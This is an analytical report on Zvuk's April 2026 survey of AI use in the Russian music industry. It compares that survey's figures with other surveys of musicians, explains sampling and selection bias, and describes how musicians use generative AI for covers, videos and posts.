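# The April 2026 Zvuk survey of AI use among Russian musicians

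## What did the Zvuk survey find, and who is Zvuk?

In April 2026 the Russian music streaming service Zvuk («Звук», "sound") surveyed 1,000 members of the music industry about artificial intelligence. It found that 85% had used AI and 61% used it regularly, mainly for the cover art, video and social media posts that accompany a release.

Much of the information needed to judge those figures is missing, including the exact dates of the survey, how Zvuk found its respondents, their professions, the wording of the questions, and any comment from the company or the people it surveyed. The share of respondents who reported each use is also missing, so readers can't tell how far cover art leads composing.

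### Reading the two percentages

The 85% is the share of respondents who have used AI at least once. It would include a producer who tried a chatbot once two years ago and never went back, as well as one who makes every video with AI. The 61% is the share who say they use AI regularly. Unless the questionnaire specifies a frequency, respondents decide for themselves what "regularly" means. A band that releases a single every four months and makes each cover with AI could fairly call that regular use, though it amounts to three images a year.

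How far apart the two measures can lie is clear from another Russian survey, MTS AI's *Использование ИИ в креативных индустриях* ("The use of AI in the creative industries"). MTS AI, a technology company, ran it with the Agency for Creative Industries and questioned 568 people, among them clients of its own. Regular users made up 43% and rare users 30.6%. A headline writer could report that 43% of these people use AI, or that nearly 74% do, and be right both times. (Even the 74% is not quite ever-use, since a person who had tried AI and given it up would presumably have answered that they do not use it.)

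The simplest reading of Zvuk's figures is that both percentages, 85% and 61%, are shares of all 1,000 respondents, and that the regular users are among the 850 who had tried AI. On that reading, 150 people had never used AI, 240 had used it but not regularly, and 610 were regular users. About 72% of those who had tried AI (610 of 850) were therefore using it regularly by April 2026. If Zvuk rounded both percentages to the nearest whole number, the exact share would still be between about 71% and 73%.

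The 61% could also be a share of the 850 users rather than of all 1,000 respondents, in which case regular users would make up only about 52% of the sample. Pollsters often put a follow-up question only to those who answered yes to the first, and a company's summary does not always make the change of base clear.

| Group | If 61% is a share of all respondents | If 61% is a share of those who had used AI |
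|---|---|---|
| Never used AI | 15% | 15% |
| Used it, but not regularly | 24% | about 33% |
| Use it regularly | 61% | about 52% |

The first reading is more likely because the result says plainly that 85% had used AI and 61% used it regularly. The questionnaire would show which reading is correct.

The 72% also supports only a limited conclusion, because it compares two groups at one moment and, judging by the figures, Zvuk did not follow anyone over time. The 240 occasional users could include people who had given up on AI, people who had started the week before, and people who need a new cover only once a year, so 240 can't be taken as the number of musicians disappointed with AI.

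Zvuk's figures also don't show why 150 people had not used AI. MTS AI did ask the non-users in its survey for their reasons: 53% doubted the quality of what AI produces, 28% preferred traditional methods, 16% had ethical or legal objections and 9% had no interest. Respondents could evidently choose more than one reason, since the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares are based on at most about 150 people, because non-users and those who only planned to use AI together made up about a quarter of the sample. These people also came from the creative industries in general. Their answers therefore only suggest what musicians might have said if Zvuk had asked.

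### Who counts as a member of the industry

Zvuk surveyed "members of the music industry", which can include managers, publicists, label staff and concert promoters as well as people who write or perform. The 61% of respondents who regularly use AI may therefore not all be musicians, and the result does not show that 61% of Russian musicians regularly use it.

The rate of regular AI use among musicians could be well above or below the overall 61%. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of the 1,000 respondents were musicians and 300 worked on the business side. If 240 of the business staff used AI regularly, the other 370 regular users were musicians, a rate of 53% among musicians. If only 120 of the business staff used it regularly, the rate among musicians was 70%.

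The survey seems more likely to overstate musicians' use of AI than to understate it. Marketing staff make covers, videos and posts every day, so they have more occasion to use AI for them than a session violinist does. But many musicians release their songs without a label and do all this work themselves, so the gap between the two groups may be small.

The mix of professions could also affect the ranking of uses, perhaps even more. A label's social media manager who uses AI every day will report using it for posts and video, because composing is not part of the job. If the sample included enough such people, promotion would rank first even if most of the songwriters who used AI used it to write songs. A breakdown by profession would show whether the ranking holds among musicians alone.

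Collecting a thousand answers does not correct selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the group it is about. A larger sample reduces only sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample's result and the true figure for the whole group.

### What "AI" covers here

The uses that Zvuk's respondents named most often mainly involve generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, video or sound from a request, usually a written one. Researchers at HSE, a university in Moscow, list the same four kinds of output. Developers train such a system on a very large number of existing examples, a process that adjusts its internal settings until its output resembles them. A musician can then ask for "an empty tram at night, in the colours of an old cassette cover" and receive a new picture within seconds, without drawing it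 or hiring an artist. Repeating the request usually produces a different picture. Musicians can generate a caption for a post or a short clip to accompany a chorus in much the same way.

AI can also produce music itself. Inglis (2026), in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, an article for the recording magazine *Sound On Sound*, describes Suno and Udio as services that let users create entire songs from simple prompts. He contrasts them with assistive AI, which helps with tasks such as cleaning up a recording but doesn't compose the song. Streaming services have long relied on another kind of AI, the recommendation algorithm, which picks existing tracks for a listener.

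All of these are called AI, so the missing wording of the questions matters again. A sound engineer who removes hiss with an AI tool but has never generated a picture or a sentence might answer "yes" to a question about AI and "no" to one about generative AI. The 85% could therefore include both people who generate material and people who only repair it. Generation probably accounts for most of the total, since covers, video and posts are the most common uses, but the figures don't show the proportion.

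### Zvuk and its place in the market

Zvuk was formerly called SberZvuk, after Sberbank (now Sber), Russia's largest bank. It is still often described as Sber's, but the technology news site CNews called it a former Sberbank streaming service in *В бывшем стриминговом сервисе Сбербанка проходят увольнения* (2026). That September 2026 article reported job cuts in Zvuk's technical department, where the company was steering employees towards leaving by mutual agreement. Zvuk's current ownership is unconfirmed. The service's newest AI product still relies on the bank's technology, running on Sber's GigaChat language model.

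Zvuk is the third-largest music streaming service in Russia by revenue. *«Ведомости»: выручка музыкальных стримингов в России выросла на 35% в 2025 году* (Aleshin, 2026) reports that the consultancy J'son & Partners estimated the market's revenue at 53.97 billion roubles in 2025, up 35.2% from the year before. Yandex Music took 54.9% of it, VK Music 20% and Zvuk 15.7%.

Zvuk's share works out at about 8.5 billion roubles. Based on the yearly changes in the same source, the market was roughly 39.9 billion roubles in 2024, and Zvuk had 14.3% of it, or about 5.7 billion. Its revenue grew by nearly half in a year. Over the same period, VK Music's share fell by 5.3 percentage points, and the gap between Zvuk and second place narrowed from 11 points to a little over four.

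These sums depend on one consultancy's estimate, and Yandex Music has published a lower one. Kulikovsky, in *Музыкальный бизнес в России в 2026-м*, reports Yandex Music's figure for 2025 as 46 billion roubles, a rise of 23%. The two estimates differ by 8 billion roubles for 2025 but, working backwards, by only about 2.5 billion for 2024, so they disagree mostly about how fast the market grew in 2025. Zvuk's revenue in roubles is therefore uncertain too. Zvuk is still a large service with good reason to have contacts throughout the Russian music business, so it could plausibly have surveyed 1,000 industry members. It is unknown whether Zvuk drew its respondents from those contacts.

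### Zvuk's own AI products

About three months after the survey, on 17 July 2026, Zvuk introduced an "AI composer" named Single («Сингл») in its app. According to CNews' *«Звук» представил «Сингл»* (2026), a user describes an idea for a song, and Single generates the music, lyrics, title and cover. The user can then save the song to a collection, add it to a playlist or send it to friends. Zvuk developed Single itself, and according to the announcement it is the first product of its format on the Russian market. The announcement also claims that Zvuk is becoming a place where people make their own tracks as well as listen to music.

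The second product, an assistant that discusses music but does not create songs, followed on 3 December 2026. CNews' *В «Звуке» теперь можно обсуждать истории об артистах с помощью ИИ-ассистента* (2026) reports that it answers questions about artists' biographies and the differences between genres, finds tracks from vague memories ("a track from the 90s about rain") and assembles playlists in the user's library. Zvuk placed a chat button with ready-made prompts on its cards of facts about performers, so that a listener reading about a singer can start asking questions with one tap. Artem Lebedev, Zvuk's chief executive, presented the assistant as an addition to recommendations that gives listeners more freedom in how they search for and choose music.

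Both products give Zvuk a commercial interest in how the public sees AI in music. J'son & Partners estimates that subscriptions bring in 99% of the Russian streaming market's revenue, so a service earns more mainly by attracting subscribers, keeping them or charging them more, and new features can help it do so. A song-making tool is easier to promote if professionals already treat AI as an ordinary part of their work, and the survey's 85% result gives that impression. Single also produces cover art, one of the main uses of AI in the survey.

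Zvuk has also used its own research to support a product. When it rebuilt its app in October 2026, it cited its own studies, in which listeners' main demand was for control over recommendations, and presented the new design as the answer. CNews' *Музыкальный сервис «Звук» запустил персонализированные сценарии вместо общего потока треков* (2026) also reported the company's first results: people were playing streams based on a particular artist 2.3 times as often as before, and streams from their own collections 20% more. Zvuk took the increase as proof of demand. But the redesign had put artist streams on the opening screen, and people tend to tap a prominent button more whether or not they had wanted it, so the figures may be accurate without showing demand.

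The April survey calls for the same caution. A company with something to sell can influence a survey without falsifying answers, through whom it invites, how broadly it defines AI and which results it puts in the headline. Details on these points are missing. Zvuk's commercial interest is a reason to ask for the questionnaire, but it isn't evidence that the 85% or the 61% is wrong. Zvuk would also have had a practical reason to want accurate answers, since it depends on the industry it surveyed.

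The result also counts somewhat against the suspicion. Zvuk was about to launch a song generator, so the most useful finding for the company would have been that musicians were composing with AI. Instead, respondents put covers, video and posts first.

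## Why do surveys of musicians give such different figures?

Zvuk's figures are near the top of a wide range. Between September 2025 and March 2026, other organisers surveyed musicians about AI and published headline figures from 21% to 87%. These figures differ mostly because the organisers defined AI use differently and surveyed different groups of customers, readers or members. The survey dates explain much less of the difference.

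### Who asked whom

Companies that sell software or sounds to musicians ran most of the recent surveys, mostly among their own customers. LANDR, for example, launched an automatic tool for mastering (the final adjustment of a recording before release) twelve years ago. In its *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025), 87% of 1,241 people from the company's community used AI "somewhere in their workflow", which could mean technical work, creative work or promotion.

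*Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), a study by the research company Water & Music and Moises, found that 67% of 1,525 musicians had used AI for music-related work in the previous 12 months. Moises makes an app that uses AI to split a song into its parts, so that a guitarist can remove the recorded guitar and play along. About 80% of the musicians surveyed came through Moises' mailing list and apps, and the rest through Water & Music's newsletter and social channels. Water & Music warns that the sample "does not represent every musician".

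The same study found that 78% of professionals and 60% of hobbyists used AI. Professionals were people who earned some income from music and didn't call themselves hobbyists, while hobbyists called themselves that and earned nothing from music. The published counts don't quite match these percentages, as they show AI use by 370 of 461 professionals (80%) and 352 of 552 hobbyists (64%). Either way, AI use was 16 to 18 points higher among professionals.

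Muse Group owns the notation program MuseScore, the audio editor Audacity and the guitar site Ultimate Guitar. Its *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026) puts recent use of AI features at 70% among users of the company's products.

Tracklib has the opposite commercial interest, since it sells extracts from human-made recordings for producers to reuse. Its *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,734 producers recruited from the company's social media following, and only 32% said they currently used AI to make music. The press release, *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), overstates even that result, since 38% of the producers were against AI and 45% were neutral.

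Sound On Sound worked with Sonarworks, which sells speaker and headphone correction software and an AI voice product, on a survey open to producers, engineers and other creators worldwide. The invitation, *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey*, asked for five to eight minutes and offered entry into a prize draw for headphones and software. Owsinski's *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech* reports that about 21% were regular users, almost 49% were still experimenting and about 15% were not interested. The charts show 1,194 respondents, which Sonarworks rounds to more than 1,100 and Inglis to almost 1,200.

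The nearest Russian comparison is the survey by MTS AI and the Agency for Creative Industries, but only 13 of its 568 respondents worked in music. About half were designers or artists.

Rights societies, which collect royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers, can contact all their members, so their surveys reach well beyond the users of one product. Their figures are lower and older. The consultancy Goldmedia surveyed members of GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* reports that 35% of 15,073 members had used AI in their work. A 2024 sequel, also titled *AI and Music*, reports a share of 38% among 4,274 members of the Australian and New Zealand society APRA AMCOS.

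Two more societies finished their fieldwork in January 2025. SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) found that 34% of 1,257 Spanish members had used AI. Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025) found that 47% of 1,108 respondents in Finland had done so. All four results reflect an earlier stage of the technology and can't be used as estimates for 2026.

| Organiser | When | Sample | Recruitment | What the question covered | Result |
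|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvuk | April 2026 | 1,000 | Unknown | Exact wording unknown | 85% have used AI; 61% use it regularly |
| Muse Group | March 2026 | About 1,240 | Users of its own products | AI feature in a music tool, last 3 months | 70% of those familiar with such features; about 53% of everyone |
| Water & Music for Moises | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,525 | About 80% through Moises | AI for music-related work, last 12 months | 67% |
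| Tracklib | October 2025 | 1,734 | Its social media following | Current use in music production | 32% |
| LANDR | 30 Sept–6 Oct 2025 | 1,241 | Its own community | Use anywhere in the workflow, including promotion | 87% |
| Sound On Sound and Sonarworks | Autumn 2025 | 1,194 | Open invitation with a prize draw | Current stage of AI use | 21% regular; 49% experimenting |
| MTS AI and the Agency for Creative Industries | Not stated | 568 (13 in music) | Creative workers, including MTS AI clients and participants in agency projects | Whether they use AI, and whether regularly or rarely | 43% regularly; 30.6% rarely |
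| Teosto | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 1,108 | Email to all members, partner organisations, social media | Any music-related use | 47% |
| SGAE | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 1,257 | Email to members | Ever used in musical work or creation | 34% |
| Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS | May–June 2024 | 4,274 | Members of the society | Ever used in work with music and creation | 38% |
| Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM | Oct–Nov 2023 | 15,073 | Members of the societies | Ever used in work with music and creation | 35% |

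### Why Muse Group's 70% is nearer 53%

*Do Musicians Really Hate AI?*, Muse Group's article about the survey, states that 70% of the musicians already use AI tools. The detailed results show that the 70% can't be a share of everyone who took part.

Muse Group appears to have calculated its figures for AI use only from people who called themselves somewhat or very familiar with AI features in music tools. It reports that 45.58% of people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI feature in the last three months and 49.66% had not. Those shares correspond to 67 and 73 people out of 147. About 199 people of that age took part, and exactly 147 of them called themselves somewhat or very familiar with these features. The same match appears in every other age group and at every skill level.

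So the 70% covers only the people who already knew about such features, 937 by this reckoning. Of these, 653 had used one, which gives the published 69.7%. Working from the percentages also gives a full sample of about 1,240, which Muse Group rounds to 1,200. The 653 users are about 53% of that full sample.

The other 303 people had at most heard of AI features. A few may have used one without knowing it, so 53% is a minimum, but the true share is probably not much higher. Including these people lowers the rate most among beginners, many of whom weren't familiar with AI. Their rate falls from 56% to 29%, while that of professionals falls from 76% to 60%. If Zvuk's 61% is a share of AI users only, the share of all the musicians it surveyed would also be lower.

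### How much chance can explain

The usual measure of sampling error is the margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The multiplier 1.96 sets the margin so that, in about 95 samples out of 100, the true figure lies within it.

For Zvuk's 61%, the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000 is about 0.0154, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If Zvuk had drawn its 1,000 respondents at random, the true share of regular users would probably lie between 58% and 64%. The margin on the 85% is smaller, about 2 points, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

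Chance could account for the difference between Zvuk's 85% and LANDR's 87%, but not for the 55-point difference between LANDR and Tracklib, which would have a margin of error of about 3 points. With only 13 musicians in the MTS AI survey, a figure of 43% would have a margin of about 27 points either way, so one could learn almost nothing about Russian musicians from their answers alone.

A margin of error applies only if chance decides who answers. No organiser in the table is known to have drawn a random sample, yet two of the rights societies publish margins of error, Teosto of 3.2 points either way and SGAE of 2.82. SGAE emailed its members an invitation, and they decided for themselves whether to spend about 25 minutes on a questionnaire about AI. Its figure matches what a slightly stricter version of the formula gives for 1,257 people and an evenly divided answer. That margin would be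 correct if SGAE had picked members at random and all of them had replied.

SGAE argues that its respondents match its membership in profile. A match on age, sex and income is reassuring, but respondents may still differ from other members in their interest in AI, which matters more because it can affect whether someone opens an email on the subject.

### How much selection can explain

A simple calculation shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose AI users are *r* times as likely to answer a survey as everyone else. If the true share of users is *p*, then users and others turn up among the respondents in the ratio *rp* to 1 − *p*. The share that the organiser observes is

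*q* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

Rearranging gives the true share:

*p* = *q* / (*r* − (*r* − 1)*q*)

With Zvuk's 61% and *r* = 2, the true share is 0.61 / 1.39, or about 44%. Zvuk's respondents would include 610 regular users and 390 others. If one in five regular users and one in ten of the others replied to the invitation, the 610 would have come from 3,050 regular users and the 390 from 3,900 others. Regular users would then make up 44% of the 6,950 people invited.

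The value of *r* here is assumed for illustration, because nobody has measured it for the Zvuk survey. If AI users were one and a half times as likely as non-users to answer, a reported 61% would mean a true figure of 51%. If they were twice as likely, the true figure would be 44%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 34%. A reported 85% would fall to 74% if users were twice as likely to answer.

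An error of 17 points is more than five times the sampling margin. If ten times as many people had replied at the same two rates, 6,100 regular users and 3,900 others would have answered, and the result would still be 61%. The sampling margin would shrink to about 1 point, making the wrong answer look more precise. The GEMA and SACEM survey, with 15,073 respondents, has a sampling margin below 1 point but is no better protected against selection bias than the others.

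The bias can also push a figure down. People who fear AI have a strong reason to answer a survey about it, particularly one from the society that defends their royalties. The heads of GEMA and SACEM took the high number of replies as a sign of how worried their members were. If members who had never used AI were twice as likely to reply as those who had, the observed 35% would correspond to a true share of about 52%. The rights societies' figures may therefore be too low, which makes them a poor basis for adjusting other surveys' figures downward.

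### Does recruitment account for the spread?

Recruitment affects the figures through the same formula, because *r* also covers who is invited. Anyone who has used LANDR's mastering tool has used AI, so a survey of LANDR's community starts with many AI users. Tracklib sells human-made samples and attracts a different following. The results, 87% at LANDR and 32% at Tracklib, are consistent with what each company sells.

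But recruitment alone could explain that gap only if its effect were very large. LANDR found 6.7 users for each non-user, and Tracklib found about 0.47. In the formula, selection multiplies the true ratio of users to non-users by *r*, so *r* would have to be about 14 times as large for LANDR as for Tracklib. That isn't impossible with two such different customer lists, but the companies also asked about different things, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

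Recruiting from an AI app's own lists raises the number of AI users in a survey, but not everyone on those lists reports using AI. In the Moises survey, 504 of the 1,525 respondents said they hadn't used AI for music-related work or weren't sure. Only about 300 respondents came from outside Moises' lists, so even if all of them were among the 504, about 200 people on the lists didn't report using AI. Some may follow the company without using the app, or may use it only for fun and not count that as work. Others may not regard splitting a song into parts as AI.

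The mix of professionals and amateurs has a limited effect on a survey's total. At the rates published in the Moises survey, a sample of only hobbyists would have given about 60% and a sample of only professionals about 78%, so changing the mix could move the total by 18 points at most.

The difference between professionals and hobbyists also fails to explain why Sound On Sound's survey produced the lowest headline figure. Inglis reports that over 70% of its respondents were working professionals with more than ten years' experience. If professionals use AI more than hobbyists do, that sample should have produced a high figure. Inglis also presents the respondents' experience as grounds for confidence that the results are representative, but experience in the trade can't show that the readers who answered resemble those who didn't.

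Owsinski objects that electronic, ambient and hip-hop producers don't generally read Sound On Sound, which would skew the result. He bases this on figures in which 68% named jazz and blues and under 3% named electronic dance music, but these appear to be answers to a question about which genres will best resist AI. Inglis reports that 38% of respondents work in electronic music and about 24% in ambient and new age. The sample may well be skewed, but a lack of electronic musicians doesn't seem to be the reason.

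### Does the definition account for it?

The best evidence for the effect of wording comes from surveys that asked the same people several questions. Recruitment and date are then the same for every answer, so only the question can explain the difference.

Teosto's results are the clearest example. In Finland, 35% of respondents had used AI in making music, for example in composing, writing lyrics or mixing, and 27% had used it for other music-related work, such as marketing and cover art. The 47% in the table includes anyone who had done either, so about 15% had done both. Of those who used AI in making music, 80% said they used it "very little" or "fairly little". The remaining fifth, who used it quite a lot or very much, were about 7% of all respondents.

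A report on this one group of Finnish musicians, surveyed in the same few weeks, could therefore give a headline figure of 47%, 35%, 27% or 7%. Differences in who was surveyed don't explain any of that 40-point range.

The figure drops similarly in Spain when only habitual use is counted. In SGAE's survey, 34% of respondents had used AI in musical work at least once, but 61% of those users said they had only experimented with it in isolated projects. About 8% of all respondents used it habitually for composing.

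The Sound On Sound figure also looks much less unusual when the categories match. Its 21% covers only regular users. Adding the 49% who were experimenting gives 70%, close to the 67% in the Moises survey, which counted any use within a year. The gap between the two surveys shrinks from 46 points to 3, even though they recruited respondents in quite different ways.

LANDR used the broadest definition, covering 52 ways in which AI can help with creation or promotion. More people report using AI when asked about a long list of uses than when asked a single question, because the list reminds them of uses they had forgotten or hadn't thought of as AI and gives them many chances to say yes. If 4% of musicians had taken up each of the 52 uses, independently of the others, about 88% would have at least one. Real uses cluster in the same people, so the effect would be smaller. It is unclear how LANDR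 arrived at its 87%, so the example shows only that a very high total can come from uses that are each rare.

Tracklib asked the narrowest question: "Do you currently use AI in your music production?" This excludes people who have stopped using AI, and most producers would take it to exclude cover art and social media posts too. Tracklib's 32% is close to Teosto's 35% for making music. LANDR's and Tracklib's findings about musicians' behaviour may therefore differ less than their headlines suggest.

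Respondents can also interpret the same question differently. Muse Group asked what people understood by "AI features" in music tools. About 40% thought of generating new content, 32% of help with technical tasks, and 19% of suggestions such as chords; the rest weren't sure. Someone who thinks of AI as generating new content could use it to clean up recordings every week and still answer that they don't use AI.

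There is some evidence that how musicians understood the term "AI" affected their answers. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to equate AI with generation (48%) and the least likely to report recent use. Those aged 45 to 54 were the most likely to think of technical help and reported the most use. But the 25-to-34 group thought of generation almost as often as the youngest group (47%) and reported far more use, so the meaning of the term can't be the whole explanation. The youngest group was also the most hostile to AI in general.

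The meaning of "regular" use varies just as much. Goldmedia reports that 38% of APRA AMCOS members had used AI and 33% used it "on a regular basis". If both are shares of all members, 87% of those who had tried AI by mid-2024 were regular users, which is very different from the findings in Finland and Spain. If the 33% is a share of users, only about 13% of members were regular users. Goldmedia gives members as the base for its figures as a whole, which favours the first reading, but the 87% is odd enough to leave some doubt.

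### Does the date account for it?

Timing can't be the main reason the recent surveys differ. The figure for AI use was 87% in LANDR's survey, which closed on 6 October 2025, and 32% in Tracklib's, which ran the same month. AI tools didn't change enough within October for use to fall that far. The Zvuk and Muse Group surveys were only a month apart in 2026, yet their figures for any AI use differ by 15 points on Muse Group's published base and by about 32 points on its full base.

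Over longer periods the date of a survey should matter, but these surveys are a poor measure of the trend. The rights societies' figures hardly rise, from 35% in Germany and France in late 2023 to 38% in Australia and New Zealand in mid-2024 and 34% in Spain at the end of 2024. Each figure comes from different countries, so national differences could be hiding real growth.

Finland is the only case in which one organiser asked twice. Teosto's *A third of music authors are already using AI* (2023) reported that about a third of music authors had experience with AI tools. By January 2025, 47% used AI for some music-related purpose and 35% used it to make music. Teosto describes steady growth, which is plausible, but use rose by about 14 points in little over a year if the earlier question covered any music-related use, and barely rose if it covered only making music.

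Teosto also compared its results with those from Germany and France by age group. Finns reported more use at every age, with 55% against 51% among those aged 25 to 34 and 35% against 25% among those aged 55 and over, so a younger sample doesn't explain the higher Finnish total. But the Finnish survey took place more than a year later, so it's unclear from this comparison whether Finns were keener on AI or had just had more time to try it.

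In LANDR's survey, 69% of respondents said they were using more AI tools than the year before. This suggests heavier use among people who may already have been using AI. A producer who goes from two AI tools to three counts towards the 69% without raising the share of musicians who use AI.

### Where this leaves Zvuk's figures

Zvuk's 85% is close to LANDR's 87%, probably because both count the use of AI for promotion. Zvuk's respondents used AI mainly for covers, video and posts, so the survey question must have been broad enough to include these uses. Tracklib's 32% and Teosto's 35% count only music-making, so they aren't directly comparable with Zvuk's figure for all uses.

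Zvuk's 61% is harder to reconcile with the other surveys. On the simplest reading of its figures, 72% of those who had tried AI used it regularly. Regular users made up 58% of regular and rare users combined in the MTS AI survey, and about 30% of regular users and experimenters combined in the Sound On Sound survey.

Promotion may again be part of the reason, because musicians do it for every release. In Spain, 48% of those who used AI for marketing and similar work did so often or almost always, compared with 24% for composing. But the Zvuk survey's later date would also raise its figure. The figure would be higher still if the sample included business staff, if "regularly" had a loose meaning, or if AI users were more willing to respond. Zvuk's survey differs from each of the others in several of these ways, so no comparison in the table can show how much each contributes.

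Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of how respondents were chosen would require changing one at a time. Zvuk could measure the effect of wording by giving the same 1,000 people Sound On Sound's answer options. To measure the effect of how respondents were chosen, it could put its own questions to members of a Russian rights society.

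## Why do musicians use AI for covers, video and posts?

A musician who releases a song also has to publish pictures, video and text, usually without training in making them. A lack of skill and time is the best-supported explanation for why respondents to the Zvuk survey used AI mostly for promotion. Many musicians also feel they have less at stake in a cover image than in a song, although their behaviour only partly supports this. Lower cost probably matters too, but its effect is harder to test.

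### What a release needs besides the recording

Streaming services require a cover for a single and set rules for it. In the forum post *AI - where else in music?*, a member of the band In Progress says the band sketched a cover for its first single, then used AI to make the rectangular image square and remove some writing, as the rules required.

The artist also has to announce the release date, post short clips for apps such as TikTok and Instagram, and put a longer video on YouTube. The longer video may be filmed, animated simply, or a lyric video that shows the words as the singer sings them. Artists also post regularly between releases. Princesval's *See how musicians are using Artificial Intelligence in music* lists nearly all of these tasks among the 52 uses in LANDR's survey, along with release timelines and promotional photographs.

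Musicians spend a good deal of their working week on promotion. *Global musicians face the same 'streaming paradox', new study finds* (Prey and de Rijk, 2026) describes a March 2025 survey of 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. Of those surveyed, 69% spent more time promoting their music online than a few years earlier, and 23% spent more than half their working time on tasks such as updating social media, planning tours and communicating with fans.

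Much of the pressure on musicians is to make video. *In Sync* (2026), from Berklee, a music college in Boston, reports on a national survey of 1,003 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors (people who choose songs for films and advertisements). Three quarters of the musicians (75.3%) had felt pressure to make video alongside their music. According to Berklee's announcement of the study (2026), 75.9% of all respondents thought video directly shaped career outcomes.

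The research company Praxia Insights ran the survey without telling respondents who had commissioned it. Adobe, which sells video-editing software and AI image tools, supported the study but didn't control recruitment or analysis. The sample is a bigger concern than the sponsor, because 92.2% of respondents put their own original music into video projects, a high share for a group that includes marketers. The survey seems to have reached mostly people who already work with both music and video, so the pressure on musicians in general may be lower. A belief that video shapes careers also doesn't show that a given musician would earn less without it.

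### How AI makes a cover, a clip and a post

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and the Russian model Kandinsky, use a method called diffusion. Developers take a huge number of captioned pictures, add random noise to them (something like the static on an old television) and train the model to predict which part of each picture is noise. Making a new cover reverses the process:

1. The artist writes a request, or prompt, such as "an empty tram at night".
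2. The software converts the words into a list of numbers that stands for their meaning.
3. It fills the canvas with random noise.
4. The model removes some of the noise, guided by the numbers, and repeats this until a picture remains.

The starting noise is different each time, so an artist can generate as many candidate images as they want from one prompt. Many tools also accept a negative prompt, which describes what to keep out of the picture.

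A video model can apply the same method to several seconds of frames at once, which helps keep a face or a coat the same across frames. The artist can start from a written description or a finished picture, such as the cover, and ask for the tram to pull away. To illustrate a passage of a song, an artist can write a scene for each line of the lyrics, generate the scenes separately and cut them to the beat in an ordinary video editor.

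Musicians can draft posts with a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece and adding it. An artist might supply the song's title, the release date, a link and two old posts as a guide to tone, then ask for an announcement and three shorter captions. The draft may mention a concert that doesn't exist or include a sentence the artist would never say. The artist has to check the facts, rewrite whatever sounds wrong and decide how much of the story behind the song to make public.

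Someone still has to choose the idea for an AI-made cover or clip, pick one of many candidates, fix errors and crop the result to the required shape. Someone should also read the tool's licence, which may restrict publication.

### One single with AI visuals

Russian musicians were using AI visuals well before the Zvuk survey. In April 2021 the group Cream Soda released a video for "Melancholia" that two media artists made with three early AI models. The band found the images for the word "melancholy" too gloomy and asked the artists to try other models for the chorus. The video had passed 2.2 million views by April 2024.

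That history comes from *AI Visualization as a New Trend of Extra Monetization of Streamed Music* by Budnik, Guryanov and Evpak (2024), three researchers at HSE. They also tested whether AI videos could renew interest in independent artists' songs and bring in extra income. Between August 2023 and February 2024, they posted AI videos on YouTube, without paid advertising, for three acts from HSE's own label, Media Sharks: the singer Jennie Moz-Art, the indie-rock duo W&V, and Yoshshka («ЕШШКА»), a virtual singer they invented for the study.

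The team behind Yoshshka's December 2023 single "Virtual Me" («Виртуальная я»), for example, used Kandinsky to generate the singer's portrait. They asked for a red-haired woman with a stern face in a cyberpunk style, gave "bright lipstick" as the negative prompt, and chose one of several pictures. Repeating the prompt kept producing the same three or four recognisable faces, and a more precise request could change the hair or expression but not the face itself.

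For the video, a media artist working as Viktor Smurt wrote prompts for the scenes, and Kandinsky generated moving images. He then joined the scenes in two editing programs and added effects to the choruses. Throughout the experiment, he often changed his plan to suit the images instead of refining the prompts. He had little choice with some scenes, because Kandinsky couldn't produce a cat catching a fly and sometimes gave the woman a beard when a prompt called for a man and a woman.

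These were the limits of the tools available in the winter of 2023–24. In May 2024 the musician Washed Out released a much more realistic video for "The Hardest Part", which the director Paul Trillo made with OpenAI's video model Sora. According to Budnik and colleagues, Trillo spent six weeks on it, had no budget and edited together 55 generated scenes.

Trillo's video is also the only one of these examples with a published time and cost. Budnik and colleagues estimate what their videos earned but not what they cost to make, and the saving on either song would depend on what a filmed video would have cost. The zero budget for Trillo's video doesn't count six weeks of a director's work. AI may have replaced the camera crew, locations and actors, but an independent musician without a willing director would still have to do the editing or pay for it.

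### How viewers reacted to the HSE videos

The team asked 42 people, most of them in creative occupations, about the "Virtual Me" video. The song was also partly made with AI, so their answers concern the music as well as the visuals. The video appealed to 53% and did not appeal to 28%, while 20% were indifferent. About half watched to the end, and about 10% stopped within seconds.

The team recruited the 42 respondents from Jennie Moz-Art's active contacts, who presumably wished her well. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The result shows that a friendly audience didn't reject an AI video.

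Two later surveys covered W&V's songs. "Oversized Sweater" had a softly animated video, while "The Witch and the Vampires" used mainly still pictures. Fewer than 15% disliked the typical AI quirks in the first video, compared with about 45% in the second, so how an artist uses AI may matter to viewers as much as whether they use it.

The researchers also asked which technique was more expressive. Of those who answered, 36.4% chose animation, 27.3% said both equally, 18.2% chose still pictures and 18.2% chose neither. These percentages match 4, 3, 2 and 2 people out of 11, or twice as many in each group. The researchers treat the result as proof that animation will gradually displace still pictures, but one or two dozen answers are far too few to support that.

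About 70% saw no great difference between W&V's videos and AI videos for songs by famous Russian rock bands. But the only other answer available was that W&V's video was clearly worse. Both sets of videos used AI, and nobody compared an AI video with a filmed one for the same song.

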